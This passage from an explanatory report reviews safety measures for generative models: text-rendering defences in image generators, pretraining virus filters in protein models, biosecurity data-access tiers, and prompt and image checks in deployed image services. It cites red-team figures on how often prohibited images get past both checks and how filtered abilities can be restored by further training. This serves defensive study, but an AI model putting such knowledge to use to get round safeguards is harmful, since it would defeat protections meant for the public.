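To protect open-weight models too, the researchers looked for ways to change the model itself. They first tried three existing methods. One of them, AURA, was designed for language models and weakens the neurons that are active when a model produces toxic text. The other two were Safe-CLIP, the safety-trained text encoder, and the concept-erasure method of Gandikota and Materzyńska's team.

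The researchers measured the effect by edit distance, the number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into another. If a model writes "trvck" for "truck", the distance is 1. Models sometimes add unrequested text, such as a whole newspaper page, so the researchers used the closest match anywhere in the picture. A good defence raises the distance for offensive words and leaves it unchanged for harmless ones.

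The AAAI conference version of *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, by Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues, reports the following increases. The last three rows show their method, which fine-tunes only the layers that draw text.

| Method | Model | Increase for offensive words | Increase for harmless words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURA | Stable Diffusion 3 | 2.56 | 2.20 |
| Safe-CLIP | Stable Diffusion 3 | 2.87 | 2.65 |
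| Concept erasure | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 3.30 | 2.10 |
| Selected layers | Stable Diffusion 3 | 3.63 | 2.07 |
| Selected layers | DeepFloyd IF | 4.72 | 3.78 |
| Selected layers | SDXL | 5.69 | 4.75 |

AURA damaged harmless words almost as much as offensive ones. The erasure method seems more selective, but it doesn't work with Stable Diffusion 3, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 could barely render text to begin with.

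The increases in the Safe-CLIP row may be wrong. They don't match the paper's before-and-after figures, but they would if two columns had been swapped. In that case, the true increases would be 1.87 and 0.95, making Safe-CLIP about as selective as the new method. However, a simpler edit distance that counts all the text in the picture rose by 7.94 for offensive words and 6.60 for harmless ones, which supports the researchers' view that Safe-CLIP damages both.

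The researchers' own solution changed between the two versions of the paper. In 2025, they fine-tuned the two CLIP text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3 so that a prompt with an offensive word got nearly the same encoding as one with a harmless substitute, such as "stuff bag" for "scumbag". The edit distance rose by 2.05 for offensive words and only 0.75 for harmless ones. The results were less favourable on a score for how many of the right letters appeared, which fell from 90 to 60 for harmless words but by only about 23 points for offensive ones.

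The conference version reports that fine-tuning the encoder consistently did worse than changing the image generator and doesn't suit every architecture. Earlier research had found that a few attention layers are mostly responsible for drawing text. The team generated pairs of pictures that differed only in whether they showed the offensive word or its substitute, then trained those layers to produce the harmless picture from the offensive prompt. Restricting the training to these layers mattered, since changing all of Stable Diffusion 3's attention layers of the same type raised the distance for offensive words by only 0.49.

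People also judged the pictures, recognizing the offensive text in 78.7% of cases before the change and 26.6% afterwards. For deliberately misspelled slurs, which the training had not included, the rate fell from 76.4% to 11.5%. Recognition of harmless text also fell, from 83.4% to 55.4%. The method targets offensive words to some extent, but few people who make posters or menus would accept a model that garbles so much ordinary text.

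### Tasks that nobody trained the model for

Developers want image models to write text in pictures, but models can also develop abilities that nobody planned. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a starting picture and a written instruction, then checked whether the eight-second video it produced carried out the task. "Zero-shot" means that the model was not trained for that task.

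Researchers at Google DeepMind analysed 18,384 videos. They tried 62 tasks twelve times each and judged the results themselves, then measured seven tasks more systematically. The tasks included finding the edges of objects, removing a background, simulating the use of tools, sorting numbers and solving mazes.

Veo 3 solved 78% of 5-by-5 mazes when given ten attempts at each, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced five months before Veo 3. When asked to line up all the animals in a picture, Veo 3 got the number right up to 93% of the time, while Veo 2 did about as well as chance. Veo 3 scored 0.77 on edge detection, compared with 0.90 for the best specialized model. Google's image generator Nano Banana matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but failed on all the irregular ones. In visual analogies, Veo 3 handled changes of colour and size but did worse than chance on reflections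 and rotations.

A maze counts as solved if any of the ten videos is right. If all the mazes were equally hard, a success rate of 14% per attempt would reach 78%, by the same formula that Creţu and colleagues used to count attempts. The user would still have to pick the correct video, which is easy for a maze but harder for a problem whose answer the user can't check.

It is also not always clear which part of the system solved the task. Google's service uses a language model to rewrite each prompt before the video generator receives it, and the researchers think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. For mazes, symmetry puzzles and robot navigation, they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, could not reliably find the answer from the picture alone.

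### Seeing and planning

In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded that video models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own. They tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning, generating six videos per prompt. The model could trace short paths in simple scenes but almost always failed on long routes with many branches.

*ViGoR-Bench* (Han, Huang et al., 2026) tested more than 20 generators on 20 kinds of task, such as sorting rubbish into bins and solving equations. Veo 3 reached the right result in 8.4% of cases and Sora 2 Pro in 10.1%, although their videos looked smooth and coherent, which the researchers call an "illusion of reasoning". The image generator Nano Banana Pro reached 46.4%.

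The scores for video models may be somewhat too low because Han's team judged the last frame, and Wiedemer's team had noticed that Veo tends to keep animating a scene after completing the task. The judge was also a language model, and human experts agreed with only 79% of its ratings of final results. But newer generators, including Veo 3.1 Lite and Seedance 2.5, also did poorly on a stricter test. *MindTopo* (2026) reports that none of 1,890 videos passed every check on the steps they showed.

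The evidence is better for tasks that depend on seeing. Di, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, compared image generators with specialized vision models on 11 benchmarks. In outlining the object that a question refers to, Nano Banana 2 scored 70.3, compared with 62.5 for the best specialized system. On manga drawings it scored 55.4, compared with 18.0. The specialized models were much faster and better at estimating distances. Some generators, such as Seedream 4.5, produced no usable outlines.

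Di and colleagues also caution that some of these abilities may have been planned. They did no extra training themselves, but they can't know what closed models were previously trained on. Qwen-Image-Edit estimated distances better than the other general generators, and its developers state in their technical report that its training included examples of that task.

### No class of images to delete

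A filter cannot identify training images that "solve a maze", because a red line through a maze is a solution only if it fits the maze that the user supplied. Deleting all pictures of mazes would probably not remove the ability, because the model can learn about walls, paths and moving objects from ordinary pictures and videos. Users can also disguise the problem. Wiedemer and colleagues point out that a maze could take the form of a Pac-Man game or an apartment seen from above.

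A developer could filter out writing by deleting every training picture that contains text, but the model would then have trouble drawing a shop sign or a book cover. Deleting only the pictures that contain slurs would leave the letters in other pictures, and a model that can spell "truck" can probably also spell slurs it has never seen in a picture.

With open weights, users could also add a missing ability with little extra training. Han and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-Edit on 10,000 computer-generated mazes, first on correct solutions and then with rewards for good attempts. Its success rate rose from 2% to 97%, while Nano Banana Pro's was 11%. The training mazes were larger than any in the test, so the model had not simply memorized the answers.

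### Image generation inside a general model

For some current systems, it is hard to say which tasks fall outside the intended domain. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) observes that developers have optimized many video models for creative production, so solving a puzzle at least departs from their main purpose. A general multimodal model has no such narrow purpose. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) describes an image generator based on the reasoning model Gemini 3 Flash. The generator accepts text, images, audio and video, and returns images and text. A written answer is therefore an intended output, and it may hardly matter to the user whether the answer is inside the picture or next to it.

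ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has a thinking mode that can search the web, reason about a request and produce several pictures from one prompt. If a user asks for a poster about an election result, the system can look up the figures before drawing it. Filtering the training images would not limit what such a system can look up or reason through in words.

OpenAI tested whether Images 2.0 could deliver dangerous knowledge this way. It prompted the model for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make biological toxins or other dangerous substances, and had a bioweapons expert review the results. In a few cases, the expert found the pictures accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI therefore chose safeguards as if the model had high capability in biology and wrote an image-specific version of its biological safety policy.

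Such pictures are likely to become more accurate. OpenAI lists better infographics among the improvements in ChatGPT Images 2.5, and its *Deployment safety* page already includes a card for version 2.6.

### The case for leaving most tasks alone

Developers probably don't need to restrict most unplanned tasks. A video generator that solves mazes harms nobody, and many other unplanned abilities are useful. Wiedemer and colleagues expect video models to replace most specialized vision models once they are cheap and reliable enough, as language models replaced separate programs for translation and summarization.

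In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Nano Banana Pro on its original training data mixed with a small amount of data for vision tasks. The new model matched or beat specialized models that, like it, had not trained on the test datasets. People preferred its pictures to the original model's in 53.5% of comparisons and its edits in 47.8%, so the fine-tuning did little or no harm to its ability to generate and edit pictures. Removing vision abilities could make a model worse at its intended job, since an image editor has to tell an object from its background.

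OpenAI's card gives this view some support. It reports no evidence that Images 2.0 poses a meaningful risk in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, because an image model can't write and run code in the way those risks require. A user could copy code out of a picture, but getting the code from a chatbot would be more convenient.

The argument is weaker when a picture contains something a chatbot would refuse to write, as with the toxin infographics. But the danger there comes from the subject, so a developer can restrict that subject in both text and pictures without trying to remove the model's ability to draw infographics.

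People may also rely on an ability that nobody has tested. For example, someone could ask an image editor to outline a tumour in a scan and get a neat line in the wrong place. When Di and colleagues asked generators to map which way the surfaces in a picture were facing, some produced maps that looked plausible but were entirely inaccurate. Developers should tell users which tasks they have tested, though they don't have to block every request for an untested one.

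## Protein and genome models: leaving viruses out of the training data

Developers who don't want a biology model to help design dangerous viruses can leave viral sequences out of its training data. They can identify these sequences because public databases record which organism each one comes from, whereas nobody can list the pictures that teach a model to solve mazes. The developers of two open-weight models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, filtered their data this way, and a study from October 2026 measured the effect of such a filter on models of different sizes.

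### Sequences in, sequences out

A genome is a long string of DNA with four chemical letters, called nucleotides. Parts of it are instructions for making proteins, the molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. A protein is also a string, with 20 kinds of amino acid as its letters, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists write both kinds of string as text, so developers can train models on them with the same methods they use for language models.

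Evo 2 learns to predict the next nucleotide in a DNA sequence, much as a language model learns to predict the next word (*Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*). Given the start of a sequence, it writes a continuation. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the nonprofit institute and the chip company NVIDIA trained the model on 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 128,000 genomes. The New York Times (2026) reports that Arc scientists used AI to write genomes for new viruses, then made the DNA, and that the resulting viruses could infect bacteria.

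A user can give ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, part of its three-dimensional structure or some keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. Its predecessor, ESM-2, takes only a sequence with some letters hidden and predicts the missing ones.

Researchers often use these models to judge a sequence rather than to write one. Suppose a mutation replaces one amino acid in a protein with another. The researcher hides that position and compares the probabilities that the model gives the two letters:

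score = log P(new letter | rest of the sequence) − log P(original letter | rest of the sequence)

A very negative score means the new letter fits badly, so the mutation probably damages the protein. Researchers test a model by ranking many mutations by score and comparing that order with the order given by laboratory measurements. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

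Predicting the effects of mutations is useful in medicine. The Arc Institute reports that Evo 2 was over 90% accurate in telling harmless from potentially harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. The same ability applied to a virus could help vaccine researchers anticipate how it will change, or help someone make it more dangerous.

### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out

Evo 2's training data excludes viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, but includes viruses that infect bacteria. The developers wanted to "preempt the use of Evo for the development of bioweapons" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). They released the model's parameters, code and training data, so they could not rely on checks in a hosted service.

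Evo 2 did badly on the excluded viruses. When prompted for them, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model also predicted poorly how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. The BRCA1 result shows that the model remained useful outside the excluded group. But no version of Evo 2 was trained with the excluded viruses, so these results can't show how much of the weakness came from the exclusion. A model might do badly on viruses anyway, because they evolve quickly and differ greatly from one another.

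According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed virus-related data from ESM3-open's training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The filter removed 10.6 million sequences, a small number compared with the 2.78 billion natural proteins in the training data. The developers also removed about 14% of the function keywords that the full model accepts, so that users could not request a viral protein or a toxin by keyword. Text-to-image developers have no close equivalent, because their models accept free text.

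The company also trained a model of the same size without the filter. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations was 0.28 without the filter and 0.17 with it on viral proteins, and 0.46 and 0.45 on other proteins. The developers noted that 0.17 is about what a general table of amino-acid substitutions achieves, which contains no information about any particular protein family.

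The filter had less effect on structure prediction. Accuracy for viral proteins fell only from 0.60 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. A likely reason is that all proteins fold according to the same physics, so a model can learn much of what it needs from non-viral proteins.

Other developers have set different limits. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model trained on viruses. Its developers judged the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of those viruses infect humans. The same paper mentions that the web server for AlphaFold 3, a structure-prediction model, refuses certain viral proteins.

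Leaving viruses out also makes the models less useful to people who study them. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which presents a model made for virology, cites biosafety as one of the obstacles to using the ESM and Evo models in that field.

### Five sizes of the same model

The most thorough test of such filters is *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues at the University of Oxford, AISI and other institutions. They trained the ESM-2 architecture from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the same number of training steps for each model.

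The researchers defined nested groups of viral proteins and trained separate models with each of the four largest groups removed from the training data. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and any other proteins that closely resembled them. The next removed only the viral proteins. The third removed proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi), and the fourth removed only those from viruses that infect humans. For comparison, they also trained models of every size on unfiltered data.

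They tested the models on excluded and retained proteins in three ways: filling in hidden amino acids, ranking mutations, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch after it folds.

Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the rank correlation for viral mutations by 0.124 in a model with 3 billion parameters and by 0.068 in one with 650 million. In smaller models, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. ESM3-open, which has 1.4 billion parameters, had a drop of 0.11, between the two larger models' results, although its architecture and filter were different.

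Performance on non-viral proteins hardly changed. The average error in filling in hidden letters changed by at most 0.008 nats, which means the typical probability given to the right letter changed by less than 1%. In the folding test, the two largest filtered models scored 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher than the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but 1.7 and 2.8 points lower on viral proteins.

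### Why the gap grows with size

The gap is the difference between the unfiltered model's score and the filtered model's score. It can grow even when both scores are rising, which is what happened here. The table shows how much the rank correlation improved between the smallest and the largest model:

| Training data | Improvement on viral proteins | Improvement on non-viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
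| Everything | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Without viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

From the smallest size to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models gained 0.125 less on viral proteins than the unfiltered ones. That is almost the whole gap at 3 billion parameters, so the smallest filtered and unfiltered models must have scored almost the same.

A small model has few parameters and probably uses most of them for patterns that occur in many kinds of protein. It ranks viral mutations badly whether or not it has trained on viruses, so filtering them out makes little difference. A larger model can also learn patterns specific to a family of proteins, but only if its training data includes that family. Without viral data, a larger model still does better on viral proteins than a small one because it learns more from other proteins. In this experiment, that extra learning accounted for 36% of the improvement,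 with an uncertainty range of 13% to 60%.

A developer who tests a filter on a small model may therefore wrongly conclude that it does nothing. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows with model size, but that doesn't make a large filtered model safer than a small one. The filtered model with 3 billion parameters ranked viral mutations better than the filtered model with 8 million, although it fell further behind the unfiltered model of its own size.

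It is unclear whether image models follow the same pattern. Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering had almost the same effect at two model sizes, but their larger model was only three times the size of the smaller. In the study by Maiwald's team, the largest model was almost 400 times the size of the smallest.

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also trained for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. At the two largest sizes, the models trained without viruses were still falling further behind the unfiltered ones at filling in hidden letters of viral proteins when training stopped, so full training would probably widen the gap.

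### One family accounts for most of the loss

The correlation fell by 0.124 on average, but the drop varied widely between groups of viruses. Of the 31 sets of viral mutations with laboratory measurements, six came from a single viral family. The average drop was 0.342 for those six sets and about 0.07 for the other 25, so the six account for just over half of the total loss. On the task of filling in hidden letters, the same family accounted for more than three quarters of the loss among families with enough test sequences.

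The unfiltered models also predicted hidden letters best in this family, so filtering had the most room to lower performance there. For two other families, the correlation fell by less than 0.02. The team could be confident of a real decline only in the first family, partly because some of the others had very few measurements.

The filter removed every viral protein, but its effect was uneven. It reduced the model's ability mainly in the families where training on viral proteins had helped. ESM-2 is fairly weak on viruses compared with other protein models, so a filter might reduce a stronger model's ability more, and in more families.

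Widening the filter raised the model's error on viral proteins further, but by less for each sequence removed. At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter removed 0.11% of the training sequences and raised the error in filling in viral proteins by 0.102 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the right letter by about 10%. The widest filter removed 4.8% of the sequences, over 40 times as many, and raised the error by 0.161 nats, which lowers that probability by about 15%. Since the widest filter did not measurably harm performance on non-viral proteins, a developer who doesn't need the model for virology has little reason to prefer the narrowest one.

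When the team removed only some families, the models' performance dropped mostly on those families. The models did not readily learn to fill in one family's proteins from another's. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict a small group of sequences without affecting the rest.

### A boundary drawn by biologists

Biologists have already sorted organisms into named groups, a system called taxonomy, so a filter can look up a sequence's label. This avoids the ambiguity an image classifier faces when it has to guess a label from the content, such as whether a person who looks 19 is actually 17.

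The line between viral and non-viral sequences is not always clear. Some proteins from other organisms closely resemble viral ones, and a developer must decide whether to remove them too. Maiwald's team tested both options. EvolutionaryScale built its list of viral proteins from those that matched almost nothing except other viral proteins, which avoids deleting too much. Some viral sequences also have no known family.

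A taxonomic group is a clear boundary for filtering but not necessarily the right one, because it reflects where a sequence comes from rather than what someone could do with it. Most viral proteins are of no use to an attacker, and many matter for vaccines and treatments. OpenAI made a similar choice when it removed all people from GLIDE's training images to prevent deepfakes. In both cases the harmful part was hard to pick out, so the developers excluded a large category that was easy to define.

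The side effects were smaller here than in the image experiments. Protein sequences have no background scenery that filtering would also remove, and the models evidently learned nearly everything they needed about non-viral proteins from the non-viral proteins themselves.

Composition was also weaker, because these protein models depended heavily on examples from the family in question. That dependence may not hold for every skill. Removing viruses harmed predictions of whether a mutated protein still functions more than predictions of whether it stays stable, and ESM3-open kept most of its ability to predict viral structures.

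The limit set by filtering is not permanent. Maiwald and colleagues found that further training on the removed material restored the lost performance with little compute, although larger models needed more. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls filtering effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable". Even without new training, a filtered model may contain information that its outputs don't show. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that a filtered model's internal representations still held information relevant to the excluded group. A low score on the usual tests is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned nothing about that group.

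These tests measure how well a model predicts properties of viral proteins, and nobody has established how such scores relate to the risk of harm. Maiwald's team did not release its models, filtered data or the code for the further training. That was a sensible precaution, though it makes the results harder for others to check.

### Labelling biological data by risk

If anyone can find the excluded data and train on it, a developer's filter protects only against people who don't try. Some researchers therefore want to control access to the most dangerous data itself. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort data by what an AI system could learn from it. In general terms, they are:

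| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, including most biology | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses that infect humans | Approval for each use |
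| 4 | Changes that make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Screening in advance |

The names resemble laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated. *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with one of the framework's authors, estimates that about 1% of data would face extra restrictions.

At the two highest levels, researchers would send their programs to a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. OpenSAFELY in England already handles health records this way. The parameters of any model trained there on highly hazardous data would have to stay inside. Selected people could still use the restricted material, as with the removable branches of a Pristine Model.

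The proposal would set rules for officials as well as scientists. In the United States, an independent Pathogen Data Board would write the definitions, and the rules would also bind privately funded laboratories. Scientists would get decisions within a guaranteed time and could appeal to a neutral body. Bloomfield and colleagues drew these points from experience with human genetic data, where committees at the US National Institutes of Health have sometimes taken months to answer a request and applicants have found it difficult or impossible to appeal.

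Supporters argue that data is a good place to intervene because computing power and code are widely available, while biological data takes money and expertise to produce. It also can't be recalled once it is public. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues report in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) that more than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls after a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, the 1975 meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who helped write the framework, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers now have to guess which data is risky because no expert guidance exists. Pannu wants legitimate researchers to have access to the data, but doesn't want it downloaded anonymously. Controls might also make it easier to release models openly, since outsiders would have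 less data they could use to undo a filter.

That last argument applies only to data that isn't public yet. The framework covers newly created data, but Maiwald and colleagues point out that most of the data relevant to protein language models is already public, so graded access would do little to protect a filter on a model like ESM-2. It could matter more for future models that need large new collections of laboratory measurements. Yassif, in a commentary for NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also wants to manage access to the very large datasets of the coming years, but says nobody yet knows how broad the controls must be.

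In setting the levels, Bloomfield and colleagues rank measurements of what a virus does above its sequence, because they expect traits such as transmissibility to be hard to predict from sequence alone. They acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and that the levels would need revision if models generalize well. Maiwald's results partly support this ranking, since the models learned little about one viral family from others. But the models also learned to rank mutations from sequences alone, which suggests that the gap between the levels may be smaller than the framework implies.

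Some of the proposed safeguards would be a burden, such as facial recognition and tracking how a user types, which are included at the stricter levels. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to keep data hidden from the people who analyse it, and that marks embedded in data to trace leaks are hard to preserve. Secure systems with enough computing power to train AI models would be expensive, so they want Congress to fund one that small laboratories can use. They also think the framework can't work in the long run unless every country with major biological research adopts similar rules.

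Restricted data also makes outside scrutiny harder. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders can't easily judge what a model can do when a company or state trains it on data they can't see. Private image collections raise the same problem, but with biological models the hidden data could be the most dangerous kind. A trusted research environment would need to admit independent evaluators as well as the scientists who want to use the data.

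NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes grading access to the models instead, with levels of risk for AI tools and ways to verify that users are legitimate. Unlike the data levels, this could cover a model trained on data that is already public, but it would mean not releasing open weights for the riskiest tools.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post that supports the data levels, raises the sharpest objection. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020, and vaccine developers were using the data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The framework would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak, but in January 2020 nobody knew how serious this one would become. An expert panel would have had to decide with little information,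 and even a short delay could have slowed work on vaccines and tests. The post asks for a fast exception that doesn't wait for a committee. Governments could set the conditions in advance, for example by opening the data automatically once health authorities confirm that a new virus is spreading between people. The panel could decide later whether to restrict the data again, though copies would already have spread widely.

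## Checking prompts and finished images in deployed services

Evo 2's developers filtered its training data because anyone could download the model and run it without supervision. A company that runs an image model on its own servers can also inspect each request, the resulting image and the user's account history.

### One request, from prompt to picture

Suppose a user of ChatGPT Images 2.0 uploads a photograph of her brother and types "turn him into a zombie on a film poster". According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026), text classifiers check the request before the image generator receives it, and the service refuses if they find a violation. The service would probably accept this request but might refuse one for graphic mutilation.

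In thinking mode, a reasoning model also works on the prompt. OpenAI trained it to turn harmful requests into safe ones where it can. For example, it might give a zombie grey skin and torn clothes instead of open wounds.

Another model, trained to reason about written content policies, then checks all the text and images before they reach the generator, including the brother's photograph. If it finds a violation, generation stops. Otherwise the generator draws the poster, and the same model checks the result before the user sees it.

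Checking only the prompt would miss a lot. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) collected 4,703 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion and that were likely to produce disturbing pictures. Their classifiers labelled 39% of the resulting pictures inappropriate, but a standard tool for detecting toxic language flagged only 1.5% of the prompts. The tool was designed for online comments, so a classifier trained on image requests should do better, but many of the prompts contained no offensive words for any classifier to find.

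### Steering the picture as it forms

A service that controls the denoising steps can steer an image away from unsafe content and still give the user a picture, rather than blocking the request. OpenAI's card lists no such measure, but researchers have developed several methods for diffusion models.

Safe Latent Diffusion, an early one, extends the guidance formula behind negative prompts. A negative prompt takes the place of the empty prompt ∅. Schramowski and colleagues kept the empty prompt and added a third prediction for *S*, a fixed list of 20 terms such as "violence", "nudity" and "weapons":

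prediction = *f*(∅) + *λ* ( *f*(*p*) − *f*(∅) − *γ* )

*γ* = *μ* × ( *f*(*S*) − *f*(∅) )

Without *γ*, this is ordinary guidance towards the prompt *p*. The new term subtracts the direction in which the unsafe words would move the picture. The factor *μ* has a separate value for each number in the latent. It is zero wherever *f*(*p*) − *f*(*S*) reaches a threshold, which the researchers treat as a sign that the prompt isn't pulling that part of the picture towards unsafe content. Elsewhere,

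*μ* = min(1, *s* × | *f*(*p*) − *f*(*S*) | )

where *s* sets the strength. (The paper prints "max" in place of "min", but its explanation describes an upper limit of 1.)

Suppose that, for one number in the latent, the model predicts 0 with the empty prompt, 0.3 with the user's prompt and 0.4 with the unsafe list. With *λ* = 7.5, ordinary guidance gives 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.25. With *μ* = 1, the correction changes this to 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.75, reversing the direction.

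The system can leave the first few steps alone so that the composition has time to form, and then change only details. The researchers tested four settings, which differ in strength, threshold and starting time:

| Steering | Pictures classified as inappropriate | FID on ordinary captions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 13% | 18.28 |
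| Maximum | 9% | 18.76 |

Using the same list as a negative prompt left 18% of pictures inappropriate. The classifiers' false positive rate was also about 9%, so many of the pictures still flagged at the maximum setting may have been harmless.

FID worsened with every increase in steering strength. Schramowski and colleagues still concluded that people slightly preferred the steered pictures, because participants rated them as good as or better than the originals about 63% of the time. That figure includes ties, so it doesn't show a preference.

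The right strength depends on the user. In the researchers' examples, the medium setting might put a nude figure in a bikini, and stronger settings produced something more like a dress. The weak setting often left nudity in oil paintings, which may suit an adult artist but not a child.

The method works only if the model has learned what unsafe pictures look like. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advised against removing all such pictures from the training data, whereas OpenAI had tried to remove nearly all of them for DALL·E 2. The Schramowski group's results don't rule out combining filtering with steering, since steering worked even better on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered its training data for sexual content. The group also warned that someone could reverse the guidance to make a model produce mainly inappropriate pictures.

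Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that a single list of unsafe terms is too imprecise, however strongly it is applied. Their method divides each unsafe concept into narrower ones and pairs each of those with a safe alternative, such as "clothed person" for "naked body".

At each step, the system measures the angle between the direction of the user's prompt and the direction of the unsafe concept. Once the two are similar enough, it steers for the rest of the process. It uses the model's attention layers to find the regions of the picture that match each narrower concept, and assigns each region to the best match. The correction is then

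prediction = *g* + *s* Σᵢ *M*ᵢ × ( *f*(safeᵢ) − *f*(harmᵢ) )

where *g* is the ordinary guided prediction and *s* is the strength. *M*ᵢ is a mask with high values in the region for concept *i* and zero in regions assigned to other concepts. In a beach scene, the system would move the region with the body towards "clothed person" and leave the sea mostly alone.

Kil's team compared the two methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using four sets of adversarial prompts for nudity. With the new method, 84% to 97% of pictures counted as safe, compared with 49% to 87% for Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting. The new method also changed ordinary pictures less, with an FID of 6.31 between steered and unsteered pictures, compared with 18.46 for the older method.

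"Safe" is a broad category here because it includes pictures that the judge, a vision-language model, rated as only partly free of the unwanted content. Its ratings matched people's in about 83% of cases. The method also worked less well on content other than nudity. In tests of 60 prompts each, only 58% of pictures from self-harm prompts and 47% of those from illegal-activity prompts counted as safe.

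When Kil and colleagues removed the test for when to intervene, so that the system steered at every step, the average safety rate across seven categories fell from 73.6% to 63.8%, and the images matched their prompts less well. They acknowledge that each new concept requires some examples and calibration, so a service can't just add a word to a list and expect the same results.

### What two layers of checks catch

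OpenAI tested the checks around Images 2.0 with 3,112 prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures. An automated grader classified each resulting picture as prohibited or not, by consensus of ten judgements. OpenAI then compared the two checks, one on prompts and one on images, by whether they would have stopped each prohibited picture.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
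| Prohibited pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

Thinking mode has more pictures because it produced so few prohibited ones at first that OpenAI ran the prompts again.

The image check was stronger than the prompt check in both modes, but in standard mode the prompt check caught 60 pictures that the image check missed. If the checks' errors had been unrelated, about 20 of the 685 pictures would have got past both checks. The actual number was 27, so the checks may share a few weaknesses.

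Both checks caught a smaller share in thinking mode, probably because rewriting had already removed the obvious violations and left the harder ones. Still, in both modes, slightly under 1% of attempts led to a prohibited picture that neither check would have stopped.

OpenAI expresses this as 99.1% safe output in standard mode. Most of that comes from the 2,427 pictures that didn't violate the policy, and the checks account for another 658. The other 27 of the 3,112 attempts succeeded. At that rate, the formula that Creţu and colleagues used gives someone who keeps trying a 95% chance of at least one success after about 340 attempts, though some prompts will work far better than others. Researchers were still obtaining prohibited images from leading services in autumn 2026.

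### From a blocked picture to a blocked account

A service can make repeated attempts at misuse harder by linking them to an account. For Images 2.0, OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for biological misuse across conversations, and it suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern.

OpenAI acts faster on child sexual abuse material. According to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company bans anyone who tries to generate or upload such material and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse. It compares uploads with hashes of known images and uses a classifier from Thorn to look for new ones. Human experts review a case only after a classifier has flagged it.

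Some banned users open new accounts, so an investigations team looks for them. Others reach the model through an app that another company built with it. In those cases, OpenAI notifies the app's developer, who can ban the user. OpenAI bans developers who fail to fix a persistent problem.

In November 2026, OpenAI added an earlier intervention for people who try to find abusive material through ChatGPT. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the service now interrupts them with a warning, directs them to specialist help, removes the conversation and pauses their access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities.

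### A classifier for new abuse images

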